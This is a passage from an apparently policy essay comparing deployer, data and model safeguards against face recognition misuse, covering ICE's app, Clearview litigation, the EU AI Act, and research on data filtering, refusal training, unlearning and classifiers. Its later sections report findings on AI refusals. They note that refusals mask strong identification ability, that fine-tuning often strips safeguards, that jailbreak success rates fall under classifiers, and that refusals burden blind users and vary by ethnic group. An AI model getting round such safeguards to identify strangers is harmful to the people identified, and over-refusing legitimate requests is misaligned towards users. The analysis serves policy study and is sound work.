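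The related app for local police could reach more than a thousand agencies, according to Cox. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it would draw officers into immigration decisions they have no training to make. If so, local officers checking a result would often be less able to judge it than immigration officers.

### What a rule on the deployer can require

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, a state office that runs face searches for other agencies, has a basic rule for requests. Each request must have a valid law enforcement purpose and a lawful reason, and must include the name and contact details of the person asking. The Center returns the result only as a lead, and investigators must establish any connection to the crime by other means. This procedure shuts out a stalker who doesn't work in law enforcement, and it keeps a record of the name of any officer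 who searches for a former partner.

A warrant is stricter because someone outside the police judges the reason before the search. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours.

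Rules can also limit the gallery. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras. Of all these requirements, a gallery limit built into the system depends least on the officer's conduct, since a search cannot return someone who is not enrolled. An officer can lie about the purpose of a search, and a human check depends on the judgment of the person making it. A log does not block an improper search, but it lets an auditor later compare each search with a case file.

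### Whether deployers follow the rules

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six early trials of the technology. The software produced 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 as implausible and decided to act on the other 26, but four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. Although the officers had followed the procedure, their review let through almost as many errors as it caught. The ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 suggest that the system now leaves reviewers far fewer errors to catch.

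Other deployers did not follow their own procedures. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post examined 23 US police departments that had detailed records of their face recognition searches. Fifteen had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests across the country. Neither figure gives a national rate, because departments that keep good records may not be typical, and nobody knows how many searches were run or how many mistakes went undiscovered.

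The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how a second check can fail together with the first. After the software had picked out an old driving licence photo of Williams, detectives put it in a photo line-up. They showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video. The contractor chose Williams, but this added little evidence because the software had selected the photo for its resemblance to a frame from the same video. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a face search alone, or of a line-up that directly follows one.

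Federal agencies have had trouble keeping track of their own use of face recognition. GAO reported in 2021 that staff at 14 agencies used outside face recognition systems, and that 13 of those agencies did not have up-to-date knowledge of which systems their staff used. One agency told the auditors that its employees used none, then asked the employees and learned of more than 1,000 searches. Two years later GAO found that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches before requiring any training in face recognition. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 people who had used one such service had completed training.

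A 2022 ordinance in New Orleans, one of the more detailed rules, allowed police to search only for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre and report their searches to the city council. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that for about two years officers had instead received automatic alerts on their phones from street cameras run by a private non-profit group. The arrests that followed did not appear in the reports to the council. Deployers can leave the searches that matter most out of a log unless the software writes the entries itself and an outsider can read them. Bans have similar gaps. The same newspaper found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had banned police use of face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

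Immigration enforcement is the largest test of these safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security's most recent known policy forbids officers from taking enforcement action based only on a face match. The coalition letter that EPIC sent to the department accuses ICE of treating a match from Mobile Fortify as a definitive determination of immigration status, which would make the human check worthless. That is an opponent's account, but the risk is real, because the app misidentified one woman twice, according to earlier reporting that Cox links to.

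Terren's point about incentives gives a reason to expect such failures, because an institution that gains from arrests or deportations has little reason to slow itself down. Terren also objects that the EU's AI Act offers people explanations of high-risk decisions but no clear right to overturn them. People misidentified by an app have a strong reason to correct the mistake, so a right to contest a match would add a check by someone whose interests differ from the agency's. However, contesting a match after being jailed is too late to prevent the detention.

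Rules on deployers still have some use despite these breaches. Reporters and auditors could find many of the breaches because there was a written policy and there were records to compare with it. Detroit's settlement turned a policy that detectives could ignore into an agreement that a court could enforce. But the evidence suggests that a rule is not a safeguard merely because a department has adopted it.

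### When no organisation is responsible for the search

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that private individuals could do something close to what the immigration officers do. They connected Meta's camera glasses to public search services, used a language model to read the results, and obtained names and personal details of strangers they passed. In a video of the project they greet people on the Boston subway as if they had met before. The students chose what to show, so the video is evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it does. They did not publish their code, and they told people how to remove themselves from the services.

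None of the rules described above would have stopped the students, who had no supervisor or case file and did not have to state a purpose to anyone. The EU's AI Act does not help with such users either, because its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional activity. Laws against stalking and harassment still apply to a person who uses the method to follow someone home, but they mostly take effect after the harm, and the victim may never learn how the stalker found her.

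Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. In addition to rules for end users, they want everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A law could bind each of the several companies the students depended on. A face search site could, for example, require proof that the searcher is the person in the photo, which would have made the demonstration much harder. But most of the protection would come from whoever holds the faces and addresses, so the proposal is closer to a safeguard on the data than to one on the user. It also would not stop someone from running a downloaded face-matching model on a private copy of a gallery.

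Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model also place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that burden, but that the law has no way to make them do so. For example, a woman on the subway might have to find a series of search services and opt out of each one to protect herself from a product she never bought.

### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

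A common objection to the deployment view is that governments regulate other dangerous technologies as products. Criminals can hijack aircraft and people can abuse painkillers, but regulators still certify the design of an aircraft and approve a medicine before anyone may sell it. They could examine a face recognition model in the same way.

Most certification, such as the testing of aircraft engines, deals with accidents in normal use rather than deliberate misuse. The equivalent test for a face recognition model would measure how often it confuses people and in which groups. A minimum accuracy standard might have prevented some wrongful arrests, but it would not have protected the strangers on the subway, because a more accurate model would have made the students' glasses better at identifying them.

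Regulators sometimes require changes to a product to prevent misuse. After the hijackings of September 2001, the US aviation authority required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. A locked door works without any information about a passenger's intentions, and it barely burdens honest passengers, so B in the formula above is close to zero. Face recognition products can have similar safeguards. Glasses that cannot run a face search would still take photos and play music, although a wearer could send the pictures to another service, as the students did.

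A safeguard on one product can lead people to switch to another. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, made the tablets harder to crush and inject. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose more in the US states where more people had been misusing OxyContin, because users had switched drugs. A safeguard in one face recognition model can fail in the same way as long as other capable models are easy to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want regulators to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow.

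In most countries, a patient can also get a strong opioid only if a doctor prescribes it and a pharmacist records the sale, and both can lose their licence if they break the rules. Police face searches could work similarly if an examiner outside the investigation approved each one, as New Orleans intended. The students needed nobody's approval, so for private users such a rule would have to apply to the companies that offer the search.

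## The case for safeguards on the data

A law could require face search companies to check their customers and also limit whose faces the companies may hold. People who want safeguards on the data expect the limit to be more effective. A search can correctly name only someone in its gallery, so a person who is in no gallery stays anonymous whatever model the searcher uses. The limit does not require anyone to guess a searcher's purpose, and it works equally well against hosted services and models run at home.

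Safeguards on the data require that somebody can stop a gallery of faces from forming or get its owner to delete it. Facebook deleted one by choice in 2021. Regulators in several countries have spent about five years trying to get people's faces out of the gallery of Clearview AI, a US company, with much less success.

### Facebook deletes a gallery and keeps the model

Until late 2021, Facebook could recognise its users in photos other people posted. Its researchers had trained a face model, DeepFace, on four million photos from the site, and the company stored a template, or embedding, for each person it could recognise. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, wrote on Meta's behalf that more than a third of Facebook's daily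 users had opted in.

Facebook stopped suggesting names for the people in a new photo and stopped alerting users when they appeared in someone else's. Its automatic picture descriptions for blind people, which had named someone in about 4% of photos, could still give the number of people in a picture but no longer their names.

Meta kept the DeepFace software, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). It also planned to keep working on face recognition for unlocking devices, recovering locked accounts and proving one's identity to a financial service. These uses mostly need one reference face, supplied by the person who wants the service. The photographs stayed on the site, and Pesenti encouraged users to keep tagging their friends by hand, which attaches names to faces.

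This resembles an experiment in which the model stays the same and the gallery disappears, except that Meta also switched off the recognition service. The naming stopped, as supporters of data-level safeguards would predict, but it would have stopped even if Meta had kept every template. Deleting the templates only made the decision slower to reverse, because Meta would have to compute them again, and removed a store of faces that a hacker could have stolen or a government could have demanded.

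The case provides little evidence about misuse. Facebook's system recognised only people who had opted in, and nobody published how many people had abused it before the shutdown or found another way afterwards. The deletion also did not affect other galleries, so someone whose template Meta deleted could still be in Clearview's. Clearview had been collecting pictures from social media, and Facebook had demanded in February 2020 that it stop.

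A voluntary deletion also lasts only as long as the company's policy. By January 2026, face recognition code was back in a Meta product, the app for its smart glasses.

### Clearview's gallery of scraped faces

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017, and it kept a low profile until *The New York Times* described it in January 2020. Its programs, called crawlers, search the public internet for pictures of faces and copy each one they find along with other information, according to the UK Upper Tribunal's ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). This automatic copying of web content is called scraping. Clearview then computes an embedding for each face.

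A Clearview customer uploads a photo of an unknown person and receives the other photos of that person in the gallery, with links to the pages they came from. A US appeals court notes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (FindLaw) that a search can reveal people's relationships and their political and religious affiliations as well as their names. Clearview's staff do not have to label anyone, because the linked pages already contain this information.

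Clearview claimed more than 10 billion images in October 2021. A Dutch report, Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), put the gallery at 30 billion. By October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, and the figure is now above 70 billion. These totals come from Clearview and count images, not people.

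At first, Clearview sold searches widely. A customer list leaked in 2020 showed accounts at 2,200 organisations in 27 countries, including the department store Macy's and Bank of America. Since a 2022 settlement, its US customers have been government agencies and their contractors. Ukraine's defence ministry began using the service for free in March 2022, partly to identify the dead. US police ran more than a million searches in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023. In September 2025, ICE signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million, and Customs and Border Protection bought 15 licences in February 2026.

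Some of these searches help people. In Florida, defence lawyers used Clearview to find a witness, and the court dismissed a charge of vehicular homicide against their client. Deleting the gallery would end such uses along with the harmful ones.

### Fines that nobody has collected

The table gives the main actions against Clearview and the latest step in each.

| Where | Action | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
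| France, Greece, Italy, Netherlands | Fines of about €100 million in total, and several bans | Clearview had neither challenged nor paid them by October 2025 |
| Austria | Regulator found that Clearview had acted illegally | noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and deletion order, May 2022 | Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026; no judgment by early December |
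| Canada | Joint investigation by privacy regulators | Clearview announced its exit from the market in July 2020 |
| Illinois | Settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), May 2022 | Ban on most private customers in force across the US |
| US federal courts | Class action by people in the gallery | Appeals court cancelled the settlement in July 2026 |

The Dutch decision against Clearview shows that European regulators object to how the company handles personal data. According to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary from the EDPB, which coordinates EU privacy regulators, Clearview had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in the Netherlands, did not properly inform them, and failed to answer two people who asked for their data. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million and issued four orders to end the violations, with further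 penalties of up to €5.1 million for disobeying them. France had already imposed a second penalty in May 2023, which Fortune (2024) attributes to Clearview's failure to pay its first fine of €20 million.

Clearview has no office in the EU, which makes it hard for a regulator to seize anything there. noyb has therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where prosecutors can pursue managers personally. Clearview's executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. It is uncertain whether prosecutors will act. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the case as a test of whether criminal enforcement can succeed where fines have had limited success.

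Clearview contested the fine only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national privacy regulator, lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision, accepting three of the ICO's four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and governments does not put the company outside UK law.

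Clearview then appealed. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the October 2026 hearing dealt with three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states exempts it. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether the ICO had good grounds for the fine and the deletion order.

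One of Clearview's arguments in that case supports the view that the gallery is what matters. The company says a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). A company in litigation has reason to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible. Clearview would still have its model after a deletion, but many other firms sell good models. Deleting only the faces of UK residents would also be hard, since web pages rarely state where the people pictured live.

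### A share in the company as compensation

The ACLU's settlement forced Clearview to change its practices, which the European fines have not done. Clearview may no longer give private parties access to its gallery unless it complies with the Illinois biometric privacy law, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview is based in New York and cannot ignore a US court. But the settlement limits who can use the gallery more than whose faces are in it. The faces of people in the other 49 states stayed in the gallery, and the police could go on searching it.

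The class action combined eleven lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the US whose face data was in the gallery. A retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars in damages. The parties agreed instead that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Class members in Illinois would each receive ten shares of the money, those in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

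None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal, so the lead lawyers replaced them. Two class members, with help from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that the settlement effectively required people to endorse the activity they were suing over. The concern is reasonable, because the payout would grow as Clearview sold more searches of the claimants' faces.

The appeals court cancelled the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. It sent the case back to the lower court but found nothing wrong in principle with the equity stake or with the lack of any order restraining Clearview. A new settlement could therefore leave the gallery intact too.

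The penalties have had some effect. Clearview says it does not offer its service in the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. But its gallery has grown about sevenfold since October 2021, and US agencies can still search the faces of Europeans. The European fines total roughly half of the company's 2024 value, so they would be a serious threat if anyone could collect them, but paying them would not by itself remove any faces from the gallery.

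### Europe's ban on building such galleries

The EU's AI Act applies one step earlier, when the data is collected. Article 5 bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

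Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published the same month, scraping is untargeted when a tool gathers as many faces as it can without looking for particular people. Collecting pictures of one named person is targeted, so the ban does not cover it. A database can fall under the ban even if face recognition is not its only purpose. Posting a picture on social media does not count as consent to being in a face database. The guidelines also exclude from the ban scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of invented people, since nobody uses the collection to recognise anyone. They do not bind courts.

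The ban covers systems that create or expand a gallery, so it does not clearly forbid searching an existing one. Those searches are left to the general privacy rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It is also doubtful that the ban applies to a company that scrapes European faces from the US and sells the searches only outside Europe. The AI Act mainly covers companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, and companies abroad whose systems' output is used there. Clearview could argue that it does none of these things.

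### Illinois and the right to sue

The US has no federal counterpart. The most influential state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and to get a written release. The Act counts scans of face geometry as biometric data, but not photographs. A company can therefore store holiday pictures without a release, but it may need one to compute face embeddings from them.

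Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue, without waiting for a regulator. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The appeals court in the Clearview case listed settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Facebook's settlement came in the same year that it deleted its templates. The settlement may have contributed to that decision, but Pesenti's announcement cites public concern and unclear regulation and does not mention the lawsuit.

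Potential damages under the law have since fallen. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, so a company that negligently scanned one worker 500 times could owe $500,000. Legislators amended the Act in 2024 to count people instead of scans, which reduces the same claim to $1,000. A federal appeals court has applied the amendment to older cases too, according to the law firm Sidley's article *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. A company that scans millions of people still risks billions of dollars in damages.

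The Act binds private companies but exempts state and local government agencies, as well as contractors while they work for those agencies. The Illinois model does not limit the most powerful galleries in the US, which belong to governments.

### Personal records for sale

A face search often yields only a name, but a stalker or an immigration officer wants more than that. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, can supply a home address, a phone number or the places where somebody's phone has been. The Harvard students who identified strangers on the subway needed such records to find the strangers' personal details.

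In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data they buy. ICE buys phone location data from brokers and also pays Clearview, as Cushing and Masnick describe on the technology blog Techdirt. An agency can thus buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. The gap also mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, because the company objected to a kind of surveillance that could rely on lawfully purchased data.

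Private individuals can use brokers too. Many people-search sites publish addresses from property records, voter rolls and commercial lists. A chatbot that can search the web may find those pages, so it can give out an address that its weights do not contain. If a site took a page down, every chatbot would lose that source, whereas training a chatbot to refuse affects only that chatbot.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to put many data brokers under the stricter rules for credit reporting agencies, then withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California's Delete Act goes further. It lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered brokers, who must act on these requests from August 2026. Residents still have to make the request themselves, but they can submit one form instead of hundreds.

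### Copies, foreign companies and old files

A common objection is that rules on data come too late, because others have already copied the photos. Deleting Clearview's gallery would not affect other collections of the same web pages. A stolen gallery would also be small enough to share easily, and theft is a real risk. After Clearview's customer list leaked in 2020, a security researcher found the company's source code exposed online, along with keys to its cloud storage.

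An old copy of a face gallery becomes less useful because ageing makes faces harder to match, especially those of teenagers. A ban on expanding galleries would therefore protect today's children well, but it would protect adults only gradually, as their stored pictures aged. Better models reduce this benefit because they can match older pictures.

The second objection is that a scraper can operate from a country that does not cooperate, and Clearview's unpaid fines are good evidence for this. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* replies that, under the Upper Tribunal's ruling, the law still applies to foreign companies even when they work for foreign states. The ruling settles whom the law covers, but it does not ensure that fines are collected.

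Rules on local customers have worked better. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police for using Clearview, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that the federal police had broken the law by running hundreds of searches. Such enforcement protects Europeans and Canadians from their own police, but not from a foreign agency or a stalker who uses a service abroad. A US law would be the most effective way to restrict Clearview.

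People also object that nobody can change their face after a leak, as they could change a password. Engineers have developed templates that scramble the embedding with a secret key, so that a company can cancel and reissue them. These protect a phone or a bank login, but they don't help when the photograph is public, because anyone can compute a new embedding from it. The permanence of faces is a good reason to restrict collection and to keep scans only briefly, yet DHS keeps photos from its police app for 15 years. Permanence also makes individual remedies look weak. In 2021 the privacy regulator in Hamburg ordered Clearview to delete the biometric data of one man who had complained, and noyb criticised the order for protecting nobody else.

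The hardest objection to safeguards on the data concerns legal galleries. A ban on scraping does not cover passport, visa, driving licence or custody photos, which governments can put to new uses without collecting more pictures. FBI and ICE staff were running face searches on state driving licence databases by 2019, according to Cushing and Masnick. ICE's Mobile Fortify app also searches government photos. In November 2026 London's Metropolitan Police announced a six-month pilot in which 100 officers can photograph people without consent and check them against about a million custody images, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026). Officers may do so when investigating any recordable offence, which includes most crimes punishable by prison and some lesser ones.

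Authorised staff can also misuse data that is held lawfully. Inforrm reports that, over five years, hospital trusts in England recorded more than 3,000 cases of employees looking at patient records without good reason. Those were medical records, but staff with access to a face database would be tempted in the same way to look up a neighbour or a former partner.

Privacy law addresses this problem through a principle called purpose limitation. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, although legislators can make exceptions for the police. US federal protection for drivers is weaker. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts the release of licence records but allows their release to any government agency carrying out its functions. Vermont law is stricter and forbids the state's motor vehicle department from using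 biometrics to identify licence applicants. In 2017 the ACLU of Vermont showed that the department was running face recognition anyway, and the state's attorney general suspended the programme. The department had ignored the ban for several years, but the state could enforce it without arguing about which searches were justified.

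## The case for safeguards in the model

Vermont could stop its motor vehicle department from running face searches because the department answered to the state. Governments have much less power over a gallery in another country, and little reason to close one they use themselves. People who want the main safeguards in the model start from the fact that somebody still has to run a model on those photos, and a developer can change a model before anyone else has it.

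### Few developers and many users

NEC supplies the matching technology for Mobile Fortify, so one decision by NEC could affect every officer who carries the app. A rule about when to scan someone works only if each officer follows it. A company that hosts a chat assistant has even more control, because a change on its servers reaches all its users at once, including private individuals, whom police policies don't cover.

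This argument is stronger for chat assistants than for face matching. A handful of companies make the most capable assistants, but dozens submit face recognition programs to NIST, and anyone can download a good one for free. If a single developer restricted its program, customers could switch to another.

A safeguard can also be useful without being perfect. Someone idly curious about a stranger on a train may give up after one refusal, while a private detective with a paying client will try another service. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals have made misuse harder for casual wrongdoers. But there is little evidence on how many people give up when trying to identify a face.

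*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to build in any safeguard before release, and the safeguard has to keep working after users alter the weights.

### Leaving names and faces out of the training data

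A model cannot repeat a fact it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. In one version, they removed all flagged documents. In another, for the last stage of training, they removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier classified as being about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the resulting language models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

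They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about the missing subject. Users can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites newer work in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models than from smaller ones.

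The developer of a vision-language model could apply this to identification by dropping captions that name the people in a picture, so that the model does not learn which face belongs to which celebrity. But this would do little to protect private individuals, whom the models mostly cannot name anyway. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, GPT-4 recognised prominent people but not those with few pictures online. Woolf (2025) sent several chat models a profile photo that comes up in an image search for Woolf's name. GPT-4.1 declined to identify the person, Claude Sonnet 4 described the jacket, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout found nobody notable.

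The larger problem is that filtering training data removes only what the weights would have stored. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. A face search also gets its names from outside the weights, so the search would probably work about as well if names were filtered out of the training data.

A developer could go further and leave out all pictures of faces. This would probably make a model much worse at comparing faces, but also at describing a family photo to a blind person. Even the milder version has a drawback, since unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out. Names are an extreme case because almost every news photo has a name in its caption.

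### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes only a model's answer and leaves its ability in place. In an early example, OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) reported that the company could make the version of GPT-4 that accepts images refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. The tests used photos of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees. The same method works on voices. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks technology companies' policies, OpenAI's later model GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker in 83% of test cases in an early version and in 98% when deployed.

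Refusals can hide considerable ability. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people with photos and documents, then asked models to work out which items belonged to the same person. GPT-5 refused about 45% of these tasks and got 46% of all the tasks right, but it was right on 91% of those it answered. Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public, refused about 1% and got 87% right. Refusals therefore explained most of GPT-5's apparent weakness, and anyone who got past them would have had a very capable tool.

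Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask. Blind users who tested an assistant built on GPT-4 wanted descriptions of the faces of people they met, which sighted people get by looking. *PriCBMs* (2026) asked models to detect private content in images, which could help people decide what to hide before posting a picture. Hosted models often refused, while models running on the researchers' own computers always answered. Refusal rates can also differ by the group shown. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of how models respond to pictures of people, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% of questions about Middle Eastern people. GPT-4o-mini refused fewer than 2% for every group, so such a gap is not inevitable.

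### Removing a person afterwards

Sometimes a developer learns only after training that a model should not know about somebody, for example because the person has asked for their data to be deleted. Retraining a large model without that data is very expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. A common method trains the model to give worse answers about the person while checking that its answers about everyone else stay the same.

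Unlearning in a vision-language model targets the link between a face and facts about the person. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) explains that unlearning what the face looks like is pointless, because the user who uploads a picture has already seen the face.

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught six models about 60 invented people, then used seven unlearning methods to try to make the models forget five of those people. In the largest Qwen3-VL model they tested, one method cut correct answers to direct questions about the five from 99% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers about the people the model was supposed to remember from 100% to 64%.

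The altered model could still link some information to the removed people. For facts that the original model could recall in both directions, the altered model could give the fact for a name in only 4% of cases, but the name for a fact in 60%. A model that no longer answers "Where does she live?" may therefore still help someone who starts from an address. The altered model was also more likely than the original to confirm that two separate items, such as two photos, belonged to the same removed person (78%, up from 65%). The correct answer to every question in that test was yes, so the test cannot distinguish recognition from a habit of agreeing.

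### Filters around a hosted model

A host can filter a model's inputs and outputs with small classifiers and update them without retraining the model. To prevent identification, an input filter could detect a face together with a request for a name, and an output filter could block answers that attach a name or address to a face.

A filter can also alter an image before the model receives it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had at one point blurred the faces in images sent to GPT-4, which could then describe the surroundings but not the people. Blurring works whatever the user writes, because the model never receives the face. But it also prevents every harmless use that requires seeing the face.

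The best-known measurements of classifiers concern weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that, in an automated test, its classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into answering dangerous questions from 86% to 4.4%. Requests to name the person in a photo are probably harder to filter because, unlike questions about dangerous chemical processes, they are usually not suspicious in themselves.

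### A face-matching network has nothing to refuse

All of these safeguards are easier to apply to a model that takes requests or gives answers in words. A face-embedding network receives no request and returns numbers that contain no name for a filter to catch, so it could refuse only by not processing faces at all.

Leaving a person out of the training data does not stop a model from recognizing them either. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, trained a network on 100,000 people and tested it on others. At a threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000, it accepted 98.8% of true matches for people outside the training data and practically all for people in it. Training teaches the network how faces differ in general, which also lets it tell apart people it was not trained on.

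Ordinary unlearning fails for the same reason. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, found that existing methods made a network worse at classifying the chosen people but left the embeddings of each person's photos close together, so a search could still find them. Zakharov instead trained the network to push those embeddings apart. One version, hard dispersion, pushes each photo's embedding away from the most similar embedding of the same person.

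Öztürk and colleagues compared hard dispersion with their own method, which gives each photo of a chosen person its own direction, nearly at right angles to all the others. They made the network forget 1,000 people and then searched a gallery of about 53,000. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person, at a setting meant to allow one false identification in 10,000 searches.

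| Person searched for | Original network | Hard dispersion | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, gallery built from photos used in the forgetting | 85.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten, gallery built from other photos | 67.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Not forgotten, in the original training data | 90.2% | 93.3% | 69.4% |
| Not forgotten, never in the training data | 74.4% | 64.9% | 55.3% |

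A developer can thus make a face model nearly unable to recognize chosen people, but the model also gets somewhat worse at recognizing everyone else, and this loss grows as more people are chosen. With 5,000 people to forget, the method of separate directions found only 44.7% of the people in the third row.

If an old gallery records which photos belong to one forgotten person, its owner can average the embeddings of those photos, which makes new photos of that person easier to match again. Öztürk and colleagues therefore say that operators must also delete these older records.

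A public opt-out built on this method would face further problems, though nobody seems to have tried one. The developer would need several photos of everyone who wanted to be forgotten, which would create a gallery of people who don't want to be found. Users who kept an older copy of the network could still search for them. If opting out became popular, millions of people would do it, and the results for 5,000 people suggest that the network would be useless long before then.

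### A model too weak for a national gallery

A developer might instead limit how well the network tells people apart, so that it can sort a photo album but not find one person among a country's population. No published work seems to have tested this option or the next against misuse, so most of what follows is inference from how face matching works.

The number of false matches in a search grows with the number of faces searched. If a weakened network has a false match rate of one in 10,000, comparing a stranger's face with 30 named relatives in a photo album gives a false match about 0.3% of the time, which the album's owner would hardly notice. India's Aadhaar identity system holds biometric data on more than 1.4 billion people, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). At the same rate, a search of that many faces would return about 140,000 strangers.

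The gap is narrower in practice, because grouping an unlabelled album of 2,000 faces takes about two million comparisons, and the weakened network could make almost 200 false matches among them. Grouping an album therefore requires a fairly accurate model too.

A searcher can also look through a ranked list instead of setting a threshold. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites tests on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in gallery size. If a weakened network were right 95% of the time with 1,000 people and lost five points for each tenfold increase, it would still be right 75% of the time with 10 million. That would be accurate enough for most stalkers, and one who knows the victim's city can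 search a much smaller gallery.

When a weak model fails, it tends to return the wrong person rather than no match. If an immigration agency used it anyway, the limit on the model would turn some misuse into error. Officers would stop more innocent people, especially from the groups whose faces the model confuses most.

Better models would also remain on sale. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition company, says that its latest program made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in NIST's test of visa and border photos. Weakening the model in a phone's photo album would keep that feature from becoming a search tool, but people could still get a search tool elsewhere.

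### Embeddings tied to a secret key

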